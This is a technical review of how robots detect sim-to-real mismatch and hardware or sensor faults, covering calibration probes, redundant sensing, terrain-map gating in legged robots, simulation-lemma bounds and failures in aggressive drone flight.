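*Point It, Strike It* (Yang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) used probing on hardware to help a robot arm swing a rope so that its tip hits a chosen point. For each new rope, the arm makes eight fixed calibration swings while a motion-capture system records the tip's path. A search program then adjusts 11 parameters of the simulated rope and robot to bring the simulated paths as close as possible to the recorded ones. A network uses the fitted parameters to generate eight corrected versions of the planned swing, and the system picks whichever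 of these or the original does best in the fitted simulator.

Across three ropes, this method raised the share of strikes within 5 cm of the target from 72% to 87%. When the tip also had to arrive from a given direction, the share within 10 cm and 10 degrees rose from 50% to 79%. The calibration swings contained useful information, although part of the gain comes from the correction network and from choosing among nine candidates. The 11 fitted values may differ from the true ones, because the search selects them only for how well they reproduce the paths.

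The robot calibrates once per rope and measures nothing during the strikes that follow, so it would not detect that the rope had become wet or begun to fray. Occasionally repeating one of the eight calibration swings would test for such changes. If the tip no longer followed the path that the fitted simulator predicts, something would have changed since the fit. This test can detect a fault only when the swing is repeated. With one repeat every ten minutes, a fault that appears at a random time would go undetected for five minutes on average, which is acceptable for wear but too long for a motor that fails in mid-stride.

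The choice of probe depends on how the estimate will be used. Liang and colleagues train their exploration policy to minimise the task performance lost by using estimated parameters instead of true ones, and they report better task performance than with probes that try to identify all parameters equally well. A monitor with task-focused probes would raise fewer alarms about harmless differences. It could also miss wear in a joint that the current task hardly uses, and the wear would become apparent only when the robot received a different task.

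## How can a robot tell a sensing error from a change in dynamics?

A probing movement can distinguish a load from a weak motor only if the sensors that record it are accurate. The size of a prediction error doesn't show whether the model or the measurement is wrong. An encoder that reads a joint angle slightly too high can produce the same torque residual as a payload. To tell a sensing error from a physical change, a robot needs redundant information. It can measure or estimate the same quantity in two ways that don't share the suspected fault, or it can observe the same joint in several poses, since the effects of the two usually vary differently with pose.

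### One joint in several poses

Suppose an arm link weighs 2 kg and its centre of mass is 0.3 m from the joint. Holding it still at an angle θ above horizontal takes a gravity torque of 5.9 cos θ newton metres. If the encoder reads 0.1 radians (6 degrees) too high, the model calculates the torque for the wrong angle, and the torque it fails to explain is about

5.9 × 0.1 × sin θ = 0.59 sin θ

If the encoder is right but the link carries an extra 0.2 kg at 0.3 m, the unexplained torque is

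0.2 × 9.81 × 0.3 × cos θ = 0.59 cos θ

At 45 degrees the sine and cosine are equal, so both faults produce a torque residual of about 0.42 N·m, and no measurement in that pose can tell them apart. When the link is horizontal, gravity torque is at its maximum and a small error in angle hardly changes it. The offset then produces almost no residual (0.03 N·m in an exact calculation), while the load produces 0.59 N·m. The table also includes a torque sensor with a constant error of 0.42 N·m.

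| Link angle | Encoder 0.1 rad too high | Extra 0.2 kg | Torque sensor 0.42 N·m too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° below horizontal | −0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Horizontal | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 45° above horizontal | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Straight up | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

If an offset and a load may both be present, measurements at two poses give two equations for the two unknowns, but the poses must be well apart. With noise of 0.1 N·m in each residual, measurements at 0 and 45 degrees determine the offset's 0.59 N·m amplitude to within about 0.17 N·m. At 40 and 45 degrees, the uncertainty is 1.2 N·m, twice the amplitude. A leg joint that swings through a small angle in normal walking may therefore never reach poses far enough apart to separate the offset from the load. Averaging measurements taken while approaching each pose from above and from below removes much of the effect of friction.

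Changing the pose doesn't help distinguish two faults whose residuals vary with joint angle in the same way. A torque sensor that reads 10% too high leaves a residual of 0.59 cos θ, the same as the load does at every angle. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) gives each actuator or sensor fault a signature, the directions in which it pushes the measurements and their time derivatives, and compares each signature with the span of all the others. If a fault's signature lies entirely within that span, a combination of other faults can imitate it.

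When two faults affect the same entry in a robot's equations of motion, changes in a fault estimate over time can sometimes distinguish them. *Hybrid Model-Data Fault Diagnosis for Wafer Handler Robots* (2024) studies two such faults, a tilted arm and a broken belt. A physical model estimates the size of the disturbance, and a trained classifier then uses the history of that estimate to separate the faults. The method was evaluated in simulation, and this kind of classifier needs examples of each fault, which a new robot rarely has.

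### Two routes to the same quantity

Many robots can already measure some quantities in more than one way. A joint may have one encoder on the motor and another after the gearbox. When a legged robot stands on a level floor, its leg angles imply a trunk tilt that should match the inertial unit's reading. If two estimates of the same quantity disagree, at least one is wrong, but it takes a third to show which. The estimates also have to fail independently, because two that both use the knee encoder will still agree when that encoder slips.

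A more systematic approach is to run several residuals, each sensitive to one fault and insensitive to the rest. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) constructs such a bank so that each output also estimates the size of its fault. The case study is a chemical reactor whose cooling system or analytical sensor may fail, so, as on a robot, a physical change must be distinguished from a bad reading. Footfalls make it harder to model a walking robot accurately.

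A residual intended to detect mechanical faults also contains sensing errors unless the two are separated. Garcia, Salguero and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems*, multiply commanded torque by measured velocity and subtract the power expected for the planned motion. A velocity reading that is 5% too high therefore adds 5% to the measured power of a healthy arm. They trained a network on a simulated six-joint arm to recognise normal operation, a weakened actuator, unusual friction and vibration. Altering the velocity readings after training exposed a limit of the diagnosis. The network cannot correctly identify a sensor as the cause because none of its four classes is a sensor fault.

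### Seen terrain and felt terrain

Legged robots that use cameras or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) can estimate the height of the ground in two ways. Before a foot lands, they can get the height from a terrain map made with those sensors. At touchdown, they can calculate the height at which the foot met resistance from the joint angles and the estimated position of the trunk.

A robot's terrain map is often wrong. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that a reflective metal floor appeared as a trench, snow could leave the map empty, overhanging branches became tall obstacles, and soft vegetation looked solid. *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025) notes that a robot with a forward-facing camera has to rely on memory for the ground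 beneath it, and that this memory quickly becomes outdated when the robot turns or pauses. The humanoid in that paper uses a downward-looking depth sensor instead, which would also make it fairer to compare the map with the ground at touchdown.

A height disagreement doesn't identify the sensor as the culprit. A camera may measure the top of a foam block correctly, and the foot sinks because the foam is soft, so the wrong assumption concerns contact dynamics. With a transparent block, the foot stops above the height on the map because the camera missed a solid surface. A monitor could narrow down the cause by comparing several steps:

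| Where seen and felt heights disagree | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| At every foot, by the same amount | Drift in the trunk's estimated height or in the map |
| At one foot, wherever it lands | An encoder or link length in that leg |
| At one place, for every foot that lands there | The surface itself, or how the sensor sees it |

If a robot's lower leg is 0.3 m long, a knee-encoder offset of 0.1 radians shifts the calculated foot position by 3 cm. On a single step, this error is easy to mistake for the effect of grass, but grass can't be the cause if the error persists in the same leg as the robot crosses a concrete floor.

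The terrain height measured by foot contact depends on an estimate of the trunk's height, which drifts. *Proprioceptive Simultaneous Base and Terrain Elevation Estimation for Legged Robot Locomotion* (2026) estimates both together. Foot contacts build a local map, and when a foot returns to mapped ground, the stored height corrects the trunk estimate. A dirty lens can't affect this map. The estimates could still be wrong where the ground has compacted since the last step, because the lower contact would look like an error in the trunk's height.

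### How a policy learned to discount its map

Miki and colleagues trained ANYmal's policy to cope with bad maps without labels marking which maps were bad. In simulation, a teacher policy learned to walk with perfect knowledge of the terrain. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher using proprioception and corrupted height samples. The corruption was mild in 60% of cases, shifted the map substantially in 30%, and left almost no useful information in the remaining 10%.

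The student has a recurrent memory, which combines the two kinds of sensing into an intermediate summary b′. A gate then controls how much of the map's features l also enters the final summary b directly:

α = σ(g_a(b′))

b = g_b(b′) + α ⊙ l

Here g_a and g_b are small networks, σ maps each value to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. When α is near 0, little information from the map gets through the direct path. A separate decoder, not used for control, converts b back into terrain heights that people can inspect.

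In the hardware tests, the robot prepared to step onto a foam block as if it were solid. When the foot sank, the decoded terrain height dropped and stayed low after the foot lifted off. The robot walked toward a clear acrylic block as if the ground were flat, and the decoded height rose after it hit the block. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed. It landed hard on the way down but kept its balance. Miki and colleagues report no falls in any field deployment, including a 2.2 km mountain hike. The foam, acrylic and covered-sensor tests show that the correction can happen, but they are demonstrations without success counts, so its failure rate is unknown.

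A change in dynamics can itself cause a sensing error, as happened in a test on a slippery platform. The robot's feet slid, which violated the position estimator's assumption that a planted foot stays still. The position estimate then drifted and distorted the map. A monitor that reported only a faulty map would have led the operator to look for a sensor fault, such as a dirty lens. The best clue to the actual cause is that the slip came before the distortion. The decoded friction value also fell.

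### Discounting a sensor without reporting it

An operator cannot tell from any of this that the map is unreliable. The gate consists of 96 numbers without a threshold, and a low value need not mean a fault, because the map may be of little use to the policy at that moment. Miki and colleagues acknowledge that their policy uses uncertainty only implicitly. In front of a hidden drop, it acts as if the ground continues, and the robot may step off. They suggest that an explicit estimate of uncertainty could let the robot probe uncertain ground with a foot.

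The gate may not be what protects the robot from bad maps. On simulated standard stairs, it brought the student's actions 11% closer to the teacher's when map noise was small, but only 4% closer when noise was large, so it mainly helped the policy use good maps. A policy without the gate handled bad maps almost as well. Tolerating a bad map is therefore not evidence that the policy has an internal signal for detecting one.

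A controller that silently discounts a faulty sensor can cause failures later. Miki and colleagues' controller reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while an earlier controller without terrain sensing began to get stuck at 20 cm. Because these figures come from two different controllers, they only roughly indicate how much climbing ability the newer one would lose without terrain sensing. A robot with a covered lens may walk normally across a factory and then fail at a 25 cm step that it would usually climb. An operator who knew about the lens could choose another route.

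A more recent system has a signal that would be easier to report. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a policy for a Unitree Go2 with one depth camera. The network predicts terrain features and how uncertain they are. A separate gate, trained on labels that mark when the simulated image was corrupted, produces a score between 0 and 1. The gate closes when the score falls below 0.5 and reopens only when it reaches 0.8, which prevents rapid switching. While it is closed, the policy receives zeros in place of the terrain features and walks by proprioception alone.

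In simulation, the score identified 96.9% of time steps with the kinds of corruption used in training, and 76.0% of those with stripes and reflection-like patches absent from training. It wrongly rejected 0.3–0.4% of clean steps. These errors are harmless when the score is used as a gate, because the robot can walk without vision for a moment. If each rejection raised an alarm, however, they would be a nuisance. At 50 decisions per second, a 0.4% error rate amounts to about 120 false alarms in a ten-minute walk with a clean lens. A monitor could instead raise an alarm only after the gate has stayed closed for several seconds, which would also prevent alarms from brief glare.

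Most of PROOF's robustness came from teaching it to walk without vision. Wang and colleagues tested three versions under strong image corruption on five kinds of simulated terrain. The version whose teacher had never practised with its terrain map switched off failed every run. A version with that practice but no gate or uncertainty estimate succeeded in 85% of runs on average, and the full system succeeded in 99%. The version without a gate therefore usually succeeded despite the corruption, but it gave no explicit sign that anything was wrong.

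On hardware, the full system succeeded in 173 of 180 trials with covered lenses, glare, mirrors, noise, missing images or artificial blur. Five of the seven failures occurred on stairs with artificial blur. The blur mixed each image with earlier ones, so the blurred image could look like plausible terrain from a moment ago. Such an image may be harder to recognise as faulty than a black frame, but the published success rates don't show whether the gate closed in those trials.

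Even with a clean camera, the predicted uncertainty rose during jumps over a gap because the far edge had left the view, so a monitoring alarm based on it would sound at every jump. Wang and colleagues state that the uncertainty is not a calibrated measure of error. The gate's training labels also count every uncorrupted image as good, so a sharp image of a foam block would probably leave the gate open, and the robot could detect the problem only through its foot.

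### A perceptive controller on real hardware

Terrain sensing can make a policy worse even on flat ground. In *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots*, Rytz, Ly and Havoutis (2026) compared three controllers that differed in how they used a height map. The first never used it. The second used it only in the critic, a network that scores the policy's behaviour during training and does not run on the robot. The third also gave the map to the policy, with noise added during training.

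The fully perceptive controller was competitive in simulation, but its success rate fell when the map had 10 cm of noise. On ANYmal hardware, the robot's body sagged and it followed speed commands poorly. The table gives the root-mean-square error in forward speed on flat ground, in metres per second, and the error of a learned velocity estimator.

| Controller | Speed error | Estimator error | Speed error with 6 kg | Estimator error with 6 kg |
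|---|---|---|---|---|
| No height map | 0.099 | 0.112 | 0.105 | 0.129 |
| Map for the critic only | 0.086 | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.119 |
| Map for critic and policy | 0.161 | 0.125 | no reliable value | no reliable value |

The last two cells are empty because, according to the paper's text, the third controller never carried the load, although one of the paper's tables lists results for it.

Each unloaded figure comes from about five minutes of walking, so a difference as large as 0.161 against 0.099 is hard to dismiss. It doesn't prove that map noise was the cause, because the controllers are separately trained networks. It also doesn't show that giving a policy a map is generally a mistake. Miki and colleagues' policy used a map successfully on a similar robot, with a memory that could retain information from earlier foot contacts. Rytz and colleagues suggest that their policy, which lacks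 such a memory, may need something similar. Their policy's good score with clean maps was misleading, but the simulated noise test had already exposed the weakness.

### Velocity estimates as a cross-check

The estimator errors in the table come from another form of redundancy. The learned estimator infers the trunk's speed from a short history of joint motion, trunk rotation and commands. ANYmal's built-in state estimator provides a second value, and a monitor can track the difference:

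e = √( average of (v_learned − v_onboard)² )

This estimator doesn't receive the height map, so a bad map can't corrupt it directly. If speed tracking gets much worse while e stays about the same, the map or the policy's use of it is a more likely cause than a joint encoder. The table roughly fits this pattern. The fully perceptive controller's speed error was 63% higher than the map-free controller's, but its estimator error was 12% higher.

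The same check also responds to changes in dynamics. With the 6 kg load, estimator error rose by 15% and 30% in the two controllers that carried it, while speed error rose by only 6% and 3%. The extra weight presumably changed the relation between joint motion and trunk speed that the estimator had learned. The effect is not consistent, however. When Rytz, Ly and Havoutis (2025) put 13 kg on ANYmal in *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies*, the forward estimator error fell with both controllers they tested, while the sideways error rose. An increase in e is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show what has changed.

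A low estimator error doesn't guarantee good control either, because an estimator can be accurate about a robot that is moving badly. In the same experiments, two controllers that walked unstably or tracked commands poorly had forward estimator errors of 0.086 and 0.094 metres per second, lower than the 0.103 to 0.177 of the controllers that walked safely. The controller with the 0.094 error also had the largest speed error, 0.186.

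Both velocity estimates also depend on the robot's own joint and inertial sensors, so a shared fault may shift them together. Comparing the legs gives more independent evidence. When a foot is planted, the robot can calculate its trunk's velocity from that leg's joint speeds and the trunk's rotation. If the trunk moves forward at 0.5 metres per second while one foot slides back at 0.2, the calculation gives 0.7 for that leg and still gives 0.5 for the firmly planted legs. A slippery patch affects whichever foot is on it, while a faulty encoder affects the same leg everywhere. Accelerometer errors, by contrast, accumulate, so a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared adds 0.5 metres per second to an uncorrected speed estimate after ten seconds.

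### Late and misordered observations

Delays produce errors that depend on speed. If a joint turns at q̇ and its reading arrives d seconds late, the reading is wrong by about q̇ × d. At 5 radians per second, a 20-millisecond delay produces an error of 0.1 radians, as large as the encoder offset in the arm example. The error from the delay disappears when the joint stops and changes sign when the joint reverses, while the offset stays the same. A plot of error against joint velocity therefore shows a sloping line for a delay and a flat line for an offset.

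If all readings from an encoder are late by the same amount, they remain consistent with each other, so a monitor that checks only that joint's past angles may not detect the delay. The monitor needs to compare the readings with the commands or another sensor. Commands alone are ambiguous, because a slow motor also makes the joint respond late. The inertial unit can help distinguish the two. If it shows the trunk reacting on time and only the encoder shows the movement late, the delay is in the sensing. If both show the movement late, the command path or the motor is the more likely cause.

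A late terrain map shows the terrain displaced relative to the robot. If the robot walks at 1 metre per second, a map that is 0.1 seconds old puts the edge of a stair 10 cm from its true position. The heights the robot feels underfoot then differ from the map near edges but match it on flat ground, and the displacement grows with walking speed.

Misordered observations occur when a software fault puts correct measurements in the wrong places in the policy's input. If a knee angle arrives where the policy expects a hip angle, the value will often be far outside the normal range. A swap between the left and right knees is harder to notice, because both have similar ranges and a standing robot holds them at similar angles. Once the robot walks, a command to the left knee appears to move the right one. Munn and colleagues' monitor helped them find inconsistencies in the software that passes the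 robot's state to the policy. However, their overall detection rate doesn't show how reliably the monitor catches delays or misordered observations.

A swap can be detected with a simpler check than a learned monitor. The motor drivers close their position loops with their own encoders, so a torque residual calculated directly from driver data stays near zero while the policy receives scrambled input. Comparing the policy's input with the driver data, value by value, reveals the swap even when the robot is standing still, unless the two knees are at exactly the same angle. If the drivers themselves are mislabelled, an operator can suspend the robot and move one joint at a time. Each command should change only that joint's reading.

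## When does a measured mismatch lead to failure, and which mismatches stay hidden?

Tracing a prediction error to a late sensor or a weak motor doesn't show whether the fault will make the robot fall. The simulation lemma is the best-known general link between the size of a mismatch and the harm it can do. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) traces the lemma to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002.

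### The simulation lemma

Let V_sim(s) be the total reward that a policy can expect in the simulator from state s, and V_real(s) the total on the robot. Each step earns a reward between 0 and R, and a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as an immediate one, so no total can exceed R/(1 − γ). Suppose that for every state and action, the simulator and the robot give next-state distributions that differ by at most ε in total variation. Each total is the immediate reward plus γ times the average total from the next state, s′. The immediate rewards cancel in the difference:

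V_real(s) − V_sim(s) = γ E_real[V_real(s′) − V_sim(s′)] + γ (E_real[V_sim(s′)] − E_sim[V_sim(s′)])

The first term is the same difference one step later. The second averages one function over two distributions, and since that function lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), the averages differ by at most εR/(1 − γ). If Δ is the largest difference over all states, then

Δ ≤ γΔ + γεR/(1 − γ), and therefore Δ ≤ γεR/(1 − γ)²

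With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the limit on the loss is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. The highest possible total discounted reward is 100, so the policy could lose 99% of it and still be within the lemma's limit, which makes the guarantee useless. To guarantee a loss of at most 5, ε would have to be about 0.0005.

A more careful calculation lowers the 99 to about 50. A robot loses that much if it never falls in simulation but in reality has a 1% chance of falling at every step and earns nothing after a fall. Another robot may end up in a slightly different but equally good state in 1% of its steps and lose nothing. Both robots have the same ε, so any formula that uses only ε gives the same result for both.

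Total variation is also sensitive to small physical differences. If a joint velocity is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians per second both in simulation and on the robot, the two means must agree to within 0.0025 radians per second for ε to stay below 0.01. If the dynamics are deterministic, two next states that differ by a micrometre have a total variation of 1, the maximum.

### Bounds measured on hardware

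Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap on the robot instead of assuming a value for it. They represented a four-legged robot by a "unicycle", a point with a position and a heading that drives forward and turns on command. An existing walking controller, running at 1 kHz, turned those commands into leg movements. Ten times a second, the model predicted the next position and heading from the latest measured ones. Akella and colleagues define the gap Λ as a number that satisfies

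Λ ≥ ‖ O(x₀, u) − f(M(x₀), u) ‖

for every starting state x₀ and command u. M extracts the position and heading from the robot's full state, f is the model's prediction, and O is the position and heading measured one model step later.

Because nobody can test every state and command, scenario optimisation draws N random samples and finds the smallest bound that holds for all of them. Here, that bound, Λ_N, is the largest discrepancy among the samples. It can be too low only if all N samples miss the worst ε of cases, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N. So, with confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the discrepancy in a new random sample exceeds Λ_N with a probability of at most ε.

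Akella and colleagues took 600 samples from small robots in the Robotarium, a remote-access test arena at Georgia Tech. Since 0.995^600 is about 0.05, they had 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of discrepancies lie below their measured gap of 0.198. A set of 2,400 measurements was consistent with this. On the quadruped, 100 samples gave 95% confidence that at least 97% of discrepancies lie below the gap measured there.

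They then added random disturbances of up to Λ_N to the model and adjusted each controller until it passed several hundred simulated obstacle courses. On hardware, without further tuning, all 40 reported Robotarium runs and all 10 quadruped runs succeeded. At 95% confidence, the lower bound on the true success rate is 93% for the Robotarium runs but only 74% for the quadruped runs.

Λ_N could also serve as an alarm threshold with a clearer meaning than most. Crossing it would mean that the robot had departed further from the model than under the disturbances used to test its controller. The robot might still be safe, but those tests would no longer be evidence that it was.

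At about 30 comparisons per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per comparison would produce about 90 false alarms in ten minutes. An engineer can instead set the alarm threshold using only the largest discrepancy from each normal run, as in conformal prediction. Keeping false alarms below 0.5% of runs with 95% confidence then requires 598 normal runs. The standard conformal guarantee requires only 199, because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

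More seriously, the threshold of 0.198 would miss a robot that had stopped moving. The Robotarium robots drive at up to 0.2 metres per second and turn at up to π radians per second. Each model step lasts 0.033 seconds, so the model never predicts a movement of more than 7 millimetres and 0.10 radians in one step. If the robot didn't move, the discrepancy would be at most about 0.10, roughly half the threshold. A monitor would have to compare positions over a longer interval, such as a second, and use separate limits for position and heading.

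The threshold can also miss a small error that is always in the same direction. Akella and colleagues drew a new random disturbance at each simulated step, so the disturbances partly cancelled. Without correction, 100 errors of 1 cm in random directions typically add up to about 10 cm, but 100 in the same direction add up to a metre. A controller that measures its position corrects most of this drift, but the simulated tests don't show how well it corrects for a constant disturbance. Averaging the signed errors over several seconds would reveal a constant error.

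### Bounds that depend on the state

A single limit on the mismatch has to be large enough for the worst state, so it is too loose everywhere else. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaces it with a neural network γ_i(x, u) that gives a separate limit for each state x, command u and component i of the next state. An alarm based on this network could use a tighter threshold where the simulator is more accurate.

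They train the network on a grid of states and commands so that it lies above the measured discrepancy at every grid point. To cover the points in between, they assume that the discrepancy is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the state or command changes. The guaranteed limit is then

γ_i(x, u) + L₁ √(ε_x² + ε_u²) + L₂ ε_x + L₃ ε_u

Here ε_x and ε_u are the largest distances from any state or command to its nearest grid point. L₁ limits how fast the network's output can change. L₂ and L₃ limit how fast the discrepancy can change with the state and the command, respectively.

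In one case study, a wheeled robot drives at up to 1 metre per second along each axis, in steps of 0.3 seconds. The network's limit is at most 0.11 m along the first axis, but with the published constants, the terms for points between grid points add about 0.2 m. The total can therefore reach 0.31 m, slightly more than the 0.3 m the robot can travel along that axis in one step. If used as an alarm threshold, this total would have the same weakness as the Robotarium's.

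A finer grid tightens the limit but requires more states. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) describes an earlier version that uses fixed mathematical functions instead of the network. Making the grid for a pendulum five times finer cut the highest limit on the velocity error from 0.203 to 0.056 radians per second. The pendulum's state has two dimensions, so this refinement requires about 25 times as many states. For a robot whose state has 30 dimensions, it would require 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, times as many.

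Neither paper tested its method on hardware. In both, the "gap" is the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. In each case study, the controller designed from the simple model alone failed in the detailed simulator, while the one that allowed for the gap succeeded. These results are useful evidence for the design method, but walking robots violate its main assumption because the gap can jump between two almost identical states. For example, a foot a millimetre above the floor keeps moving, whereas a foot on the floor stops.

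### Errors that feedback control hides

Akella and colleagues measured the quadruped's gap with the walking controller running. If a knee weakened and the controller compensated, the body would still move as commanded and the measured gap would hardly change. The same happens with the failing bearing described earlier, where the joint's lag stays small until the motor runs out of torque.

A quadrotor provides an example of such a limit. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to fly an 820 g drone through narrow tilted openings using an onboard camera and inertial sensing. The policies command total thrust, capped at 2.04 times the drone's weight, and three turning rates, capped at 6 radians per second.

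A drone tilted at an angle φ needs a thrust of 1/cos φ times its weight to hold its height, which is 1.0 in a hover and 2.0 at 60 degrees, just under the cap. Suppose the propellers deliver 5% less thrust than commanded. In a hover, a controller that holds height raises its command to 1.05 and the height error disappears, so even an hour of height measurements would not reveal the mismatch. At 60 degrees, the highest command produces only 1.94 times the weight, so the drone accelerates downwards at about 0.3 metres per second squared and loses nearly 4 cm in half a second.

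Turning rates have the same problem. On one course, two openings 0.8 m apart differed in tilt by about 75 degrees, and the policy drove its roll command to the limit. At 6 radians per second, a 75-degree roll takes 0.22 seconds. A drone that turned 10% more slowly than commanded would be 7.5 degrees short after that time, and the policy could not command a faster roll to catch up. A monitor should therefore record how close each command is to its limit, as well as how well the vehicle follows it.

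The quality of feedback also affects how much of a mismatch it can hide. Wu and colleagues trained one policy that received the exact position of the opening and the drone's velocity, then trained a second to imitate it from camera images and measured tilt, without direct information about position or velocity. They trained some versions without random pushes or without random variations in the drone's response. In tests on the real drone, omitting either from training made little difference to the policy with exact information, but the camera policy succeeded much less often at tilts of 60 and 80 degrees. The real drone's physics were the same in both cases, but the policy with exact information could correct errors that the camera policy could not measure directly.

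### Actions the policy never takes

Some mismatches don't show up in the recordings because the policy never takes the actions that would reveal them. Parikh and colleagues prove this for a system whose simulator has become outdated. They study a fleet of vending machines, where the action is how much stock to order, but the central argument also applies to robots.

Their theorem compares an unchanged system with a changed one. The two start in the same way and differ only in a set Z of combinations of state and action. What happens next depends only on the current state, including any hidden variables, and on the action. In the unchanged system, the simulator is correct, its best policy never enters Z, and each action in Z costs at least p in lost reward. Let N be the number of times the system enters Z. For any detector, with P₁ the probability in the changed system and P₀ in the unchanged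 one,

P₁(alarm) − P₀(alarm) ≤ P₀(N ≥ 1)

The proof uses the fact that the two systems produce recordings with identical statistics until one of them enters Z. If the policy never enters Z, the right-hand side is zero, and a monitor detects the change no more often than it raises false alarms. In the unchanged system, a detector with a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β requires actions that incur a penalty of at least p(1 − α − β) on average. This second result holds only if every action in Z carries a penalty, which may not be true of a gentle test movement on a robot.

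A walking robot's hip motor might weaken from a maximum torque of 40 N·m to 30 N·m, while normal walking never needs more than 25 N·m. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy runs would then also raise an alarm in 1% of normal walking runs with the damaged hip. The fault shows only when someone pushes the robot and the recovery step needs 38 N·m. If this happens in 5% of runs, the monitor can raise an alarm in at most 6% of all runs, and the alarm may sound only as the robot stumbles.

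Recalibrating the simulator from the same recordings does not help, even if done often. Parikh and colleagues construct a case in which an unused action gradually becomes the best one. Because the policy never takes that action, its recordings never change, and the accumulated loss eventually grows with the square of time.

There is an exception when the used and unused actions depend on a shared hidden cause. Parikh and colleagues assume a known list of K possible conditions and an unknown share for each. The recordings determine all the shares if they provide K independent equations, one of which is that the shares add up to one. Take three invented conditions of the hip motor:

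| Commanded torque | Healthy | 20% weak throughout | Stops at 30 N·m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 N·m | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| 40 N·m | 40 | 32 | 30 |

Consider three possibilities: a motor is healthy, weak at every torque, or unable to exceed 30 N·m. A command of 20 N·m identifies the motor that is weak at every torque and shows how weak it will be at 40 N·m. It can't distinguish the healthy motor from the one limited to 30 N·m, because both deliver the full 20 N·m. Adding a command of 40 N·m distinguishes all three, but this only works if the actual fault is one of those considered.

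Detecting faults that normal movement cannot reveal requires test movements like the probes described earlier. Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines to measure how much value such tests lose when nothing has changed. In the versions where mistakes were expensive, planned tests on some of the machines usually lost about 2% of the total value. Of two strategies that could try other actions on any machine at any time, one lost 16–30% and the other 87–96%. These figures do not transfer to robots, but they suggest that occasional planned test movements are better than constantly varying a working gait.

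### Failures with almost no visible mismatch

A small deviation can also cause a crash when there is little room for error. Wu and colleagues' drone is 38 cm wide and 10 cm high, and its main opening measured 60 by 20 cm. A perfectly centred and aligned drone has 5 cm to spare above and below. If its roll is wrong by an angle α and its centre is off by a distance d across the narrow side, the remaining clearance in centimetres is

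10 − d − (19 sin α + 5 cos α)

This formula treats the drone as a rectangle that passes straight through.

| Roll error | Clearance when centred | Clearance when 2 cm off centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.0 cm | 3.0 cm |
| 5° | 3.4 cm | 1.4 cm |
| 10° | 1.8 cm | collision |
| 20° | collision | collision |

A roll error of 10 degrees or an offset of 2 cm is harmless alone, but together they cause a collision. A monitor with a separate limit for each error could miss this combination. The calculation roughly agrees with an experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained a policy to pass close to the centre of each opening but not to match its tilt. On a course with three openings, the policy's roll was often within about 10 degrees of the first opening's tilt by chance, and it got through that opening 78.8% of the time. At the later openings its roll errors often reached 20 degrees, and it never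 got past the second.

The most difficult case for a monitor came from the same course, Track 5, with the policy trained for narrow openings. The three openings are close together and offset sideways, and the drone has to change its tilt by nearly 70 degrees. Wu and colleagues tested the policy on a real drone in an empty room. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position, and a computer generated the images the camera would have recorded if the openings had been there. They used the recorded flight path to determine whether the drone would have hit a frame.

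A small difference from simulation after the first opening did not guarantee that the drone would clear later openings. In the failed flights shown, the drone's state after the first opening was not significantly different from its state in simulation, but the drone hit the edge of the second or third. Other flights on Track 5 stayed close to the simulated path throughout, and their errors did not build up.

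Poor camera images are an unlikely cause, since they were rendered in the same simplified style as in training. Wu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The first is that the policy has a recurrent memory, so two drones in nearly the same state may carry different memories because their earlier observations differed. The second is that the way a drone leaves the first opening largely determines its speed and tilt, which leaves it few ways to reach the second opening, so a slightly poor decision becomes a crash. They tested neither explanation and do not report how many of these flights failed.

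If the memory explanation is right, engineers could record the policy's memory after the first opening in many successful simulated flights. A monitor could then raise an alarm when the memory at the same point in a real flight is far outside the recorded range. Wu and colleagues' data do not show whether this would have separated the failed flights from the successful ones. An alarm would also leave little time to react, because a drone flying at 4 metres per second covers a metre in a quarter of a second.

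The effect of the mismatch also depended on the size of the opening. In further tests with the real drone and generated images, Wu and colleagues made six attempts at each combination of size and tilt. With an opening 23 cm high, the camera policy did about as well as the policy with exact information. At 17 cm it did much worse at steep tilts, and at 14 cm with a tilt of 80 degrees even the policy with exact information failed every time. The drone's physics did not change between these tests, but smaller openings are also harder in simulation, so the mismatch is not the only reason for the failures.

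The timing of a change can matter as much as its size. In simulation, Wu and colleagues moved an opening sideways at 1 metre per second and stopped it abruptly as the drone approached. When the opening stopped 2 m ahead of the drone, the drone had time to adjust, and when it stopped 0.5 m ahead, the drone was still aligned well enough to get through. When it stopped 1 m ahead, the drone crashed. A monitor that measured only how suddenly the opening stopped would have given the same reading in all three cases.

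### Large mismatches that do no harm

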